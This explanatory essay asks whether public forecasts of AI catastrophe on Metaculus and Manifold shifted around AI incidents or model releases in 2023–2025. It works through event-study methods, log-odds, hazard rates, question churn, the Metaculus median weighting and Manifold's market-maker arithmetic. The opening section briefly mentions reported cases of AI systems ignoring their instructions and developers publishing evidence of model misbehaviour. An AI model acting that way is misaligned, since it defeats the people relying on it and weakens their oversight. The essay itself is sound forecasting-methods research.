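# Did AI catastrophe forecasts move on incidents or on model releases? Metaculus, Manifold and prediction markets, 2023–2025

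## What is being measured, and what is an event study?

Several websites let members of the public put a probability on a future event and keep a dated record of how that probability changes. Between 2023 and 2025, their questions included whether artificial intelligence would cause a given number of deaths, a given amount of damage or, sometimes, human extinction before a stated year. In the same period, AI companies launched dozens of stronger models, and the press reported cases in which an AI system hurt someone, helped a criminal or ignored its instructions. Do people who forecast AI disaster change their numbers when something goes wrong, when a stronger model appears, in both cases or in neither?

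The answer bears on the common hope that a small AI accident will frighten people into taking care before a large one happens. Forecasters would pay more attention to such an accident than almost anyone else, so if their forecasts don't move, we should be less confident that it would warn other people. This wouldn't be proof, because voters and legislators may be moved by seeing a victim in a way that forecasters aren't, and a forecaster who expected accidents all along has little to revise. The answer also matters to governments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, advises decision-makers to settle in advance which observable facts would make them rethink their plans. Its two examples are capability milestones rather than accidents: AI systems that finish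 multiweek software projects alone and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research.

### Where the numbers come from

Metaculus is a forecasting site without betting. Members enter a probability or a spread of dates, and the site scores them once the outcome is clear. People usually quote the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site has questions about AI disasters and about when AI will reach various levels of ability. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) expect Metaculus figures to react more slowly than financial prices because the site is not a betting market. That seems right, since members lose no money by leaving an old forecast in place.

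On Manifold, which opened in December 2021, people trade with a play currency called mana. Any user can open a market on any subject, so the site has many AI questions of uneven quality. According to *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the site also had a real-money option from September 2024 to 28 March 2025. Manifold explained to users that selected markets had a second version in a prize currency, with the same page, wording and comments but separate trades. When the company closed the scheme, it kept open only the real-money markets due to close before 3 March and told users that the mana versions would continue as usual. A mana series from these years therefore has no break, while any real-money version of a long-range question stopped early.

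In a letter to investors in March 2025, Manifold blamed its difficulties on low usage and a change in American regulation that favoured larger rivals. It also said that it planned to become the leading platform for AI forecasting, and that a significant fraction of its active users came from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Jane Street.

Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people bet real money, Polymarket in cryptocurrency and Kalshi under US federal regulation. Their AI contracts tend to cover near-term events that can be verified. Early in 2025, for example, traders on both exchanges gave OpenAI roughly a one-in-four chance of announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) before the end of the year. Those bets depended on what OpenAI would say as well as on what its AI could do. Extinction is a poor subject for such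 contracts because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

### Three kinds of question

A catastrophe question is about whether AI will cause a stated level of death, damage or extinction by a stated date. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a collection of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts last updated in June 2026, includes one on whether "AI causes over $100 million in damages due to loss of control" by December.

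A timeline question is about when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The best known is the Metaculus question on the first general AI. It requires one unified system to show general robotic skill, do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks and pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries hard to tell the machine from a person.

A conditional question counts only if something else happens first: if a global catastrophe occurs, will AI be the cause?

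The three questions measure different things, so the same news can affect them differently. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that forecasters give a 10% chance to a global catastrophe of any kind and 3% to one that AI causes. The conditional forecast, the chance that AI is the cause if a catastrophe happens, is then 3/10, or 30%. If a war scare raises the chance of a catastrophe from other causes from 7% to 12%, the conditional forecast drops to 3/15, or 20%, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

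Timelines come apart from catastrophes in a similar way. If only a very capable AI could cause the disaster in question, then

P(disaster by the deadline) = P(capable AI by the deadline) × P(disaster by the deadline, given capable AI by then).

If the two factors are 50% and 4%, their product is 2%. If a company then releases an impressive model that also behaves well, forecasters might raise the first factor to 60% and lower the second to 3.3%. The catastrophe forecast would still be about 2%, even though the timeline forecast had risen by ten percentage points. The effect also depends on the question's deadline. Moving the expected arrival of AGI from 2040 to 2035 could change a forecast about 2038 a lot but hardly change one about 2100.

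Even two questions about AI timelines can move in opposite directions around the same release. Andrews and Farboodi sorted model releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around them, then looked at other questions, such as whether a human-level AI would exist before 2040. Forecasts on those questions seemed on average to shift toward faster progress even around releases where the general-AI date had moved later, though Andrews and Farboodi call this evidence suggestive. Differences in definition alone can also change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

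### The five steps of an event study

An event study compares how a series changes around chosen dates with how it changes at other times. The method comes from finance. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces it to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits and found that the share price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. Later researchers subtracted the movement of the overall market. By the end of the 1960s, Ball and Brown's work on company earnings and Fama and colleagues' work on stock splits had given the method roughly its present form.

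In an invented example, a site has a question on whether AI will cause at least 10,000 deaths before 2040. Over 200 days, the forecast rises from 3.0% to 5.8% and the press reports four incidents.

1. Choose the dates. The researcher lists the four incidents from news reports before looking at the series. Somebody who looks for jumps first and then hunts for a headline to match will always find one.
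2. Choose the event window, the days before and after each event over which the change counts. Here it is ten days, starting the day before the news.
3. Measure the change in each window.

| Incident | Start of window | End of window | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4% | 4.0% | +0.6 |
| B | 4.3% | 4.4% | +0.1 |
| C | 4.9% | 5.4% | +0.5 |
| D | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.0 |

   The average is +0.3.

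4. Estimate the normal change. The remaining 160 days make sixteen ordinary ten-day stretches, over which the figure rose by 1.6 points altogether, or 0.1 per stretch.
5. Compare. The figure rose by 0.3 points around an incident and by 0.1 otherwise, so the excess is 0.2.

In the event study, the four incidents account for 0.8 points of the 2.8-point rise, though comparing only the start and end values might suggest that they account for all of it. Even the 0.8 depends heavily on incident A, without which the average falls to 0.2 and the excess to 0.1. MacKinlay warns that with few events, one or two cases can produce the whole result. His own worked example used 600 earnings announcements, far more than a student of AI incidents will have. To test whether an excess of 0.2 is more than luck, researchers repeat the calculation on randomly drawn placebo dates and count how often the excess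 is at least as large.

The normal change in step four is hard to estimate. In finance, it might be a share's average daily return, or the return expected given how the whole market moved that day. The forecast on a catastrophe question with a fixed deadline normally drifts down, because each quiet day leaves less time for the disaster. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years becomes about 9% after one uneventful year. A forecast that holds steady through an incident may therefore be slightly higher than it would have been without the incident.

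AI releases are also so frequent that their event windows can leave no quiet days. Andrews and Farboodi list 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, sixteen of them in 2025, and their main specification covers 30 trading days on either side of each. Every trading day of 2025 therefore falls inside at least one window. They handle the overlap with a regression that treats each day's change as the sum of separate effects from every nearby release. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, takes a similar approach with 47 AI models and adds a constant for the average daily drift, so his results are changes relative to trend. Both studies examine bond yields and use the Metaculus question only to help describe the releases. Nobody appears to have published an event study of the catastrophe questions.

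### Windows, surprise and other news

A researcher's choice of time window can greatly change the result of an event study, according to *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011). The paper estimates how George W. Bush's victory in the 2004 US presidential election affected share prices. Nine reasonable windows around election night gave answers ranging from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 2.6%. The paper instead compares changes in Bush's betting odds with changes in stock futures every half hour. Between 3 and 5 p.m., for instance, his odds dropped about 30 percentage points on leaked exit polls and the futures dropped about 0.7%, which implies that shares would be worth 2.3% more if he won than if he lost. The method's average estimate for the whole night was 2.1%.

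Their design uses the odds to measure the news and share prices to measure the reaction. With AI catastrophe forecasts the probability is itself the reaction, so the remedy doesn't carry over directly. Their formula for surprise does:

full effect = observed change ÷ (1 − π),

where π is the chance that people already gave to the event when the window opened. Suppose a certain kind of AI accident would, if it came out of the blue, raise disaster forecasts by one point. If forecasters already thought it 80% likely, they have built most of that point into their numbers, and the accident itself adds only 0.2. A flat line around an incident can mean that forecasters shrugged, or that they saw it coming.

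This problem is acute for model releases because news of them leaks early. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before OpenAI launched the model. The evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. A researcher can start the event window earlier to capture the leak, as both bond studies do, but a longer window also includes more unrelated news.

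The choice of window can reverse an event study's result. Snowberg and colleagues found that a conventional event study of the 2006 congressional elections could have shown that the Democratic capture of the House lowered the stock market by more than 2% or raised it by more than 2%, depending on whether the window included the resignation of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. AI news also bunches together. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023, and a developer may publish evidence of a model's misbehaviour on the day it launches the model. When two events coincide, a jump in the forecasts that week could be a response to either one.

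### Why a point is not always a point

The invented example measured changes in percentage points, which works within a narrow range of probabilities but is misleading across a wide one. A two-point rise doubles the risk if it starts at 2%, but barely changes it if it starts at 50%. Log-odds put both changes on a common scale. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

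At 2% the odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, and their logarithm is −3.89. At 4% the odds are 0.04/0.96, or 0.0417, and their logarithm is −3.18. Going from 2% to 4% is therefore a move of 0.71 in log-odds. Going from 50% to 52% is a move of only 0.08, about a ninth as much, and a forecaster who started at 50% would have to go to 67% to move by 0.71. The moves for incidents A and C in the table are similar in percentage points (0.6 and 0.5), but in log-odds they are 0.17 and 0.10.

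Log-odds magnify rounding errors at low probabilities, where many catastrophe questions sit. If a site shows whole percentages, a change from 1.4% to 1.6% appears as a jump from 1% to 2%. The real change is 0.14 in log-odds, but the apparent one is 0.70, so a researcher who works from rounded figures can mistake one forecaster's small adjustment for a large shift. The answer to a timeline question is a date, so changes are naturally measured in months or years.

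## Which catastrophe questions ran through 2023–2025, and what did they say?

An event study needs questions that stayed open, with the same wording, while the incidents and releases happened. Few AI catastrophe questions stayed open and unchanged throughout 2023–2025, and the oldest of those are on Metaculus.

### The long-running Metaculus questions

In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu began a set of Metaculus questions about what might kill a large part of humanity. One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI. A catastrophe here is a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. A follow-up, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more.

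Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction…* comes closest to an ordinary accident question. It covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and a companion question raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, both questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and they exclude disasters that a human ordered or that followed from negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. Researchers therefore need to check which incidents are relevant to each question. News of a criminal using a chatbot to write malware may alarm forecasters, but that incident wouldn't count toward either one.

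| Metaculus question and its number | Opened | Deadline | Community prediction (forecasters in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage (7814) | probably 2021 | before 2032 | about January 2025: 75% (135); early 2025: 80%; October 2025: 80% (141) |
| AI malfunction causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage (21553) | after September 2023 | before 2032 | October 2024: 25%; about December 2024: 25% (36); early 2025: 25%; October 2025: 40% (41) |
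| If a global catastrophe occurs, AI is the cause (1495) | October 2018 | 2100 | September 2024: 35% (368); October 2024: 37%; date unclear: 30% (384); early 2025: 40%; 2025: 28% (410); June 2026: 25% (468) |
| If AI causes a catastrophe, the population falls by at least 95% (2513) | January 2019 | 2100 | September 2024: 65%; date unclear: 57% (230); early 2025: 50%; date unclear: 45% (241) |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI (26244) | after September 2023 | five years after AGI | October 2024: 1% (70); early 2025: 7% |
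| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack (17179) | May 2023 | before 2025 | at close: 0.5% (84); resolved No |
| Major cyberattack that makes important use of a language model (19020) | September 2023 | before 2025 | at close: 0.4% (132); resolved No |

Some of the opening dates are inferred. Question 19020 opened in September 2023, and Metaculus seems to number its questions in order of creation. If so, questions 21553 and 26244 opened later, and neither can show how forecasters reacted to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Question 7814 is much older and measures damage in 2021 dollars, so it probably dates from that year.

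Most of the readings also have uncertain dates, because they come from stored copies of web pages that may have been saved after the date of the figure. The copy of question 7814 that shows 75%, with 135 forecasters, has two recorded dates, January 2025 and November 2025. Forecaster counts normally only go up, so this reading should come before the 80% reading with 141 forecasters, which appears in a list of related questions beside news stories from October 2025. But *Probability of AI-caused disaster* also reports 80% for the question in early 2025, so it isn't clear that the forecast rose during that year.

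The forecast on the 1,000-death question did rise, from 25% in three readings between October 2024 and early 2025 to 40% by October 2025. That is a move of 0.69 in log-odds, about the same as a doubling from 2% to 4%. But the number of forecasters grew only from 36 to 41, so a few people could account for the whole rise.

By contrast, the forecast that AI would cause a global catastrophe fell over roughly the same period. It was 35% in September 2024 in a copy of Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, 40% in early 2025 in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, and 28% on Metaculus at what seems to be a later point in 2025. By June 2026 it was 25% on Metaculus. The follow-up forecast on near-extinction also fell, from 65% in September 2024 to 57% on Metaculus with 230 forecasters and 45% with 241. Whether fear of an AI disaster appeared to rise, hold steady or fall through 2025 therefore depended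 on which question someone followed.

Forecasters on the same question also disagree widely. In early 2025, the middle half of forecasts on AI as the cause of a catastrophe ranged from 15% to 75%. Metaculus's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1% in October 2024 but a mean of 13.2%, so some of its 70 forecasters must have given very high numbers. A few months later, the median had risen to 7%.

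That 7% is also hard to reconcile with other forecasts on the same site. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a Metaculus forecast of 0.3% for human extinction from any cause before 2100. Both numbers could be right only if the chance of AGI before 2095 were about 4% or less (0.3 ÷ 7), but *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2030 at around 50%. The forecasts probably conflict because different people answered each question, perhaps without comparing them. The levels are therefore a poor guide to how worried forecasters are, though a change within one question can still be informative.

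Even the accident forecasts look high beside those of a panel that answers a fixed set of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 70%. Metaculus members had given 75–80% to an event causing 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, with 19 fewer years for it to happen. The much lower damage threshold may explain part of the difference.

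### Extinction and death tolls on Manifold

Manifold has many more AI catastrophe markets, but most have few traders. Unless the table gives another date, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* recorded the prices in early 2025.

| Manifold market | Deadline | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity (Eliezer Yudkowsky's market) | 2030 | 13% | |
| AI wipes out humanity (Martin Randall's market) | 2030 | 5% | |
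| AI wipes out humanity (four separate markets) | 2060, 2080, 2100, 2150 | 12–13% | |
| An AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people | 2029 | 55% | under 15 |
| An AI disaster kills at least 10,000 people | 2029 | 56% | under 15 |
| AI causes a million deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2030 | 32% | |
| AI causes a million deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 2070 | 44% | |
| An AI disaster kills at least 10 million people | 2040 | 18% (April 2025) | 9 |
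| A rogue AI causes at least a million deaths | 2040 | 15% (June 2025) | 8 |

Two of these prices contradict each other, since an AI can't be more likely to kill 10,000 people than to kill 1,000. The two extinction markets for 2030 may differ because Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is highly likely, attracts traders who agree with him. His market's rules may also contribute. It closes without an answer at the start of 2027 and returns the stakes, but traders keep whatever they have gained or lost by buying and selling, so they are betting on where the price will go. In an ordinary extinction market, a Yes bet can never pay out, so a reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called many such markets polls weighted by mana.

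Wording explains other differences. The million-death market for 2030 counts cases in which people use AI as a weapon, as well as economic damage. The death-toll markets for 2029 exclude cases in which the AI followed an authorised person's orders. Another Manifold market, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, would count a chatbot that persuaded 100 people to kill themselves, but not a traditional software bug.

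By June 2025, traders had staked 338 mana on *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* In a copy of the same market from February 2026, every price, the total staked and the number of traders were unchanged. A flat price on a market this small may only mean that nobody traded, so it isn't good evidence that eight months of AI news left traders' opinions unchanged. The market for 100,000 deaths before 2029 had 28 traders in early 2025, and its price had been fairly stable for several months, which is only slightly better evidence of steady opinion.

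### AI killing a tenth of humanity

The longest record is of the probability that AI will reduce the human population by more than 10% before 2100. The Ragnarök questions give this probability indirectly.

P(AI kills a tenth) = P(a tenth die from any cause) × P(AI is the cause, if a tenth die)

In October 2024 Metaculus had these at 30% and 37%, which multiply to 11%. In early 2025 they were 33% and 40%, or 13%.

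People who quote Metaculus on this risk usually give lower numbers. Three examples, in what seems to be the order of their source texts, are 2–2.5% in 2022, 3.99% in a post on a tournament held that year, and 5% in October 2024. Most of this apparently steady rise disappears once we check where each number came from.

The Metaculus figure of 2–2.5% comes from a comment on Samotsvety (2022), a set of AI forecasts that a group of highly rated forecasters published in September 2022. The commenter asked why Samotsvety's figure of 25% was ten times higher, and linked to a page of results by Besiroglu (2019), in *Ragnarök series*. The Metaculus figure may therefore have been three years old. The commenter didn't specify whether it was for a 10% or a 95% fall in population. Samotsvety's 25% was for a different event, a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, according to a comment on *Tetlock on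 low AI xrisk*.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote the 3.99% in a post on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters debated such risks between June and October 2022. Their footnote defines the event as an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10%. But the figure is older than the tournament. It matches, to the second decimal, the figure in the early text of Tamay's post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, which survives in an audio version. The post first appeared in February 2021, so the 3.99% almost certainly predates the comment with the 2–2.5%.

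The 5% comes from a forecaster's note in Samotsvety (2024), which describes the same event as Hadshar's, AI killing 10% of humans by 2100. The community predictions implied 11% in the same month, so the forecaster was probably quoting a different kind of average.

Besides the community prediction, Metaculus has had a second figure, the Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. For the Ragnarök questions, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* puts the implied chance of a population fall of more than 95% at 12.16% by the community prediction and 3.66% by the Metaculus prediction. A series that switched from one to the other would show a threefold change even if no forecaster had changed their forecast.

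Besiroglu's post has a better series. He revised its figures twice, each time for the same two events and with weights based on track record.

| Date | AI reduces the population by over 10% by 2100 | AI reduces it by over 95% |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% |
| June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% |

After a small fall, the forecast for a 10% loss doubled in fifteen months, a rise of 0.73 in log-odds. Forecasters don't seem to have become more pessimistic about catastrophes in general, because over the same period the forecast for a nuclear catastrophe rose less, from 1.87% to 2.86%, and the forecast for a biotechnology catastrophe fell from 2.21% to 1.52%.

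This is the clearest sign that Metaculus forecasters became more worried about AI catastrophe around the start of the period, but it is of little use for an event study because two readings fifteen months apart can't show whether the rise happened in one week or gradually. If Samotsvety's 5% used similar weights, the forecast had fallen slightly by October 2024.

A related Metaculus question is about the year in which an AI catastrophe will happen, if one does. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that the question's median had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for over a year. The post adds that few new predictions had come in, which may explain the stability here too.

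### Short-dated questions that resolved No

Questions with near deadlines should suit an event study better, because a close call this month matters more to a forecast about the next year than to one about the rest of the century. Two such Metaculus questions opened in 2023 and ran until the end of 2024.

dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely…*, set a question on whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack. The forecast stood at 0.5% when it closed. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some…* (2023) covered attacks that relied in some important way on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It closed at 0.4%. Both resolved No.

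These closing figures are low mainly because there was almost no time left. Finding out whether forecasters had been frightened earlier, say in the spring of 2024, would require the full daily history of each question. The two No answers are also weak evidence about accuracy, because a forecaster who gave each event a 10% chance throughout would have expected two Nos about 80% of the time.

Metaculus also rounds these low forecasts in its summaries, so the 0.5% became 1% and the 0.4% became 0%, which has no finite log-odds.

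### Question churn

Both cyberattack questions closed in December 2024, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to anything in 2025. The 1,000-death question and the question on extinction after AGI opened too late to cover most of 2023. Such question churn (the opening, closing, resolving and rewording of questions) breaks a series into pieces that don't match.

New questions can also take a while to become usable. Around the end of 2024, Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously…*, a group of questions on how many people a rogue AI will kill by mid-century, was still waiting for a moderator's approval and had no forecasts. A search for questions on AI deaths would also turn up Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people, will the…*, which opened in August 2024, but its 69% forecast is about whether governments' policy response would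 be insufficient.

Rewording is harder to spot because the title stays the same. In December 2025, the creator of the Manifold market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* clarified that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count, even if they built up over years and the cars were safer than human drivers. A trader who had been thinking only of sudden disasters would have good reason to raise their estimate that day without learning anything new about AI.

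The simplest remedy is to follow only questions that were open throughout 2023–2025, which leaves the Ragnarök questions, the 100-death question and a few others. This series has no artificial breaks, but the sample is biased toward what worried people in 2018 or 2021. It would also exclude all the questions best suited to studying AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Splicing keeps more of the record. If an old question and a new one were open together for a while, a researcher can use the overlap to put them on one scale. For example, if the old question implied a yearly risk of 2% during the overlap and the new one 3% (both numbers are invented), multiplying all the old question's values by 1.5 would join the two series without a jump. This works only if both questions measure the same risk. Metaculus's question on whether a cyberattack will cause a large blackout in the United States before 2028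 measures a different risk from the infrastructure question, because it is about attacks on AI systems, while the infrastructure question was about attacks that use AI.

Questions with different deadlines also need a common unit. The usual one is the yearly hazard, the chance that the event happens in any one year if it hasn't happened yet. If that chance is h every year, the chance of getting through T years safely is (1 − h)^T. This must equal 1 − p, where p is the forecast and T the number of years left. Solving for h gives

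h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

Take a question with a deadline of 1 January 2032, on which the forecast never moves from 25%.

| Date | Years left | Forecast | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 9 | 25% | 3.1% |
| January 2024 | 8 | 25% | 3.5% |
| January 2025 | 7 | 25% | 4.0% |
| January 2026 | 6 | 25% | 4.7% |

The forecast has stayed flat, but the yearly risk it implies has risen by half. If forecasters had kept the yearly risk at 3.1%, their forecast would have fallen to about 17% by January 2026. An event study using only the raw percentage would miss this change.

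The real accident questions show the same effect. The 100-death forecast was at 80% in early 2025 and again in October, but the implied annual hazard rose from about 21% to about 23%. On the 1,000-death question, it nearly doubled, from 4% to 8%. The correction hardly matters for forecasts about 2100, because three years is a small share of 77. The conditional questions don't need it, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't by itself reduce the chance that AI will be the cause if one happens.

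The formula becomes unreliable in the last weeks before a deadline. A forecast of 0.4% with seven days to go implies a hazard of about 19% a year, which is implausible. The 0.4% may come from a few people who never lowered their numbers. A researcher should drop the final months of a short-dated question before joining its forecasts to those from another question.

A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the same risk every year. Suppose a forecaster in January 2023 thinks that AI is harmless until 2028 and that the following four years carry a 25% risk in total. Three quiet years give this person no reason to change the 25%, but the annual hazard calculated from it still climbs from 3.1% to 4.7%. Many Metaculus members seem to think somewhat like this, as they consider 2027 to 2030 the most likely years for an AI catastrophe. For such forecasters, the calculated hazard rises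 slowly even without news, so only a faster rise counts as a response to news.

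## What makes the number on Metaculus or Manifold move?

The forecast on Metaculus's 1,000-death question (number 21553) rose from 25% to 40% during 2025, while the number of forecasters grew from 36 to 41. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts most of the weight, five newcomers could have caused the whole rise even if the original 36 didn't change their minds.

### The community prediction, step by step

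Metaculus combines the forecasts on a yes-or-no question in four steps.

1. Keep only each member's latest forecast.
2. Number these from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1 and the newest is n.
3. Give forecast number i a weight proportional to e^(√i − √n), where e is about 2.718. The newest forecast gets a weight of 1 and older ones get less.
4. Line up the forecasts from lowest to highest and add the weights from the bottom. The community prediction is the forecast at which the running total reaches half of all the weight.

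On a question with 41 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.92 and the oldest 0.005. The weights add up to 11.3, and the newest five forecasts account for 4.3 of that, or 38%. A few people have much less influence on a popular question, such as the one on AI as the cause of a global catastrophe, which has 468 forecasters.

| Share of the weight | 41 forecasters | 468 forecasters |
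|---|---|---|
| Newest forecast | 9% | 2% |
| Newest five | 38% | 11% |
| Oldest half | 10% | 0.1% |
| Newest forecasts needed for a majority | 8 | 29 |

As a rule of thumb, about √n people have to forecast or update before the figure changes substantially, which is six people for question 21553 and 22 for the larger one.

Suppose the newest five forecasts on question 21553 came from the five newcomers, all at 40% or above. The original 36 forecasts then hold the other 62% of the weight. Counting up from the lowest forecast, the running total reaches 50% only after about four-fifths of the original weight (50 ÷ 62), so the community prediction moves from the middle of the original forecasts to about their 81st percentile. If a fifth of the original weight was already at 40% or higher, which is plausible given how widely forecasters disagree on these questions, the community prediction rises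 from 25% to 40%.

A single newcomer would have moved the number much less. Adding one high forecast to the original 36 shifts the community prediction from the 50th percentile of the old forecasts to about the 55th, which usually makes little difference unless there is a wide gap between forecasts at that point. Because the community prediction is a median, a newcomer who enters 99% has no more effect than one who enters 41%, as long as both are above the final figure.

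The rise may also have come from existing members, because a revised forecast counts as new. If five of the original 36 had raised their numbers, they would have held 40% of the weight, and the forecaster count would have stayed the same. Members can also move the figure without changing their forecasts. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button that resubmits a member's old forecast as a new one. If the person with the oldest of 41 forecasts presses it, that forecast's share of the weight rises from 0.04% to 9%.

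The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not on their age, as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. A month-old forecast may count for little on a busy question, while a two-year-old forecast on a quiet one keeps its full weight until somebody else makes a forecast.

### Withdrawn and expired forecasts

By early 2025, Metaculus also let members withdraw a forecast they no longer wanted to keep up to date. In an example on the site's help page, Alex is at 80% and Bailey at 60%, so the community prediction starts at 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins at 20% on the second day, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws after the third. Nobody has changed a forecast, so the 20-point drop is a composition effect, a change in the group figure caused by a change in who is forecasting.

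Metaculus also now withdraws a forecast by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the member updates or reaffirms it. Members can change the percentage in their settings. On a question that runs from 2018 to 2100, a forecast lasts about eight years, so the rule makes no difference to the 2023–2025 record. On question 21553, which runs for about eight years if it stays open until its deadline, a forecast lasts about ten months.

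Expiry might therefore explain part of the rise to 40%. Suppose 20 of the 41 forecasters' forecasts have lapsed. Those 20 had only a tenth of the weight, but with 21 forecasts left, the newest five would have 53% of the weight, enough to determine the community prediction on their own. Whether this happened in 2025 depends on when the rule took effect and whether it covered existing forecasts.

Members receive an email before a forecast expires. Many people answer a question in the week it opens, so their reminders may all arrive in the same week months later. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting burst of updates for a reaction to that week's AI news.

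Switching to the Metaculus prediction isn't a way around these problems for the whole period, because Metaculus deprecated that figure in November 2024.

### How few forecasts are too few?

Trading is thin when so few people forecast or trade that one person can move the number and news can take days to affect it. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, studied 650 Metaculus questions on subjects such as wars, energy and finance, which received an average of 893 forecasts over 145 days, or about six a day.

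Question 21553 gained five forecasters in about 300 days. At that rate, about one in six ten-day event windows would include a new forecaster. The comparison with the 893 forecasts is slightly unfair because that count includes revisions by existing members, but the original 36 forecasters would have had to revise constantly to close the gap.

On busy questions, forecasts tend to arrive in bursts when there is relevant news. *Kairosis* shows this with a 2017 question on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. In early August 2017, a flurry of forecasts came in, and their level rose at about the time his campaign team handed documents on suspected Russian collusion to a Senate committee. Hassoun and colleagues say they can't establish a link between the two, but they had enough forecasts to date the shift. On a question with few forecasters, the same news might not move the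 number until someone next visited the page.

The method for finding such shifts assumes that a real change in the news prompts around ten forecasts. If each came from a different person, that would be a quarter of everyone who had answered question 21553 by October 2025.

Hassoun and colleagues also found that giving recent forecasts too much weight can make the group figure less accurate. They tested a median in which each forecast counted 10% less than the next newer one. Its mean squared error was 0.151, compared with 0.143 for a median that counted all forecasts equally. Metaculus' formula favors recent forecasts less than this in large groups, but not in small ones. With 41 forecasters, the newest forecast has 9% of the weight, close to the 10% it would have in the less accurate median. The formula probably suited questions with hundreds of forecasters, but most of the accident questions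 have far fewer.

### How Manifold sets a price

The forecast on a Manifold market is the price of a Yes share rather than a median. Traders buy Yes shares, which pay one mana each if the event happens, or No shares, which pay one mana each if it doesn't. A small market rarely has a buyer and a seller present at the same time, so traders deal with an automated market maker, a formula that always offers a price.

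The market maker holds a pool of Y Yes shares and N No shares. For a market that opened at 50%, the rules are

Y × N = constant

probability = N ÷ (Y + N).

When a trader bets on Yes, the market maker turns the mana into equal numbers of Yes and No shares, which is safe because exactly one share of each pair will pay out. The market maker adds all these shares to the pool, then gives the trader Yes shares until the number of Yes shares in the pool times the number of No shares (Y × N) is back at its old value.

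For example, a small market might open with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so the constant is 10,000. When the price is 5%, the pool holds 435.9 Yes shares and 22.9 No shares. A trader then bets 6.5 mana on Yes.

- The No shares rise to 29.5.
- To keep the product at 10,000, the Yes shares must fall to 339.1.
- The trader therefore receives 103.3 Yes shares.
- The new probability is 29.5 ÷ (29.5 + 339.1), or 8%.

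Raising the price costs N × (√(new odds ÷ old odds) − 1) mana. Here that is 22.9 × (√1.65 − 1), or 6.5 mana.

For a market that opened at another probability p, Manifold keeps Y^p × N^(1−p) constant, and the probability is pN ÷ (pN + (1 − p)Y). If the market opened at 5% with 100 shares of each kind, moving it to 8% costs only about 2.5 mana. With pools ten times larger, the two cases would cost 65 and 25 mana.

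Manifold has offered new users 1,000 mana to start trading. A newcomer who spent all of it on Yes in the 6.5-mana market would push the price from 5% to 99%. Real markets are somewhat sturdier because other traders can leave standing offers that absorb part of a large bet. Someone may also notice the jump and bet against it, but this is less likely when hardly anyone follows the market.

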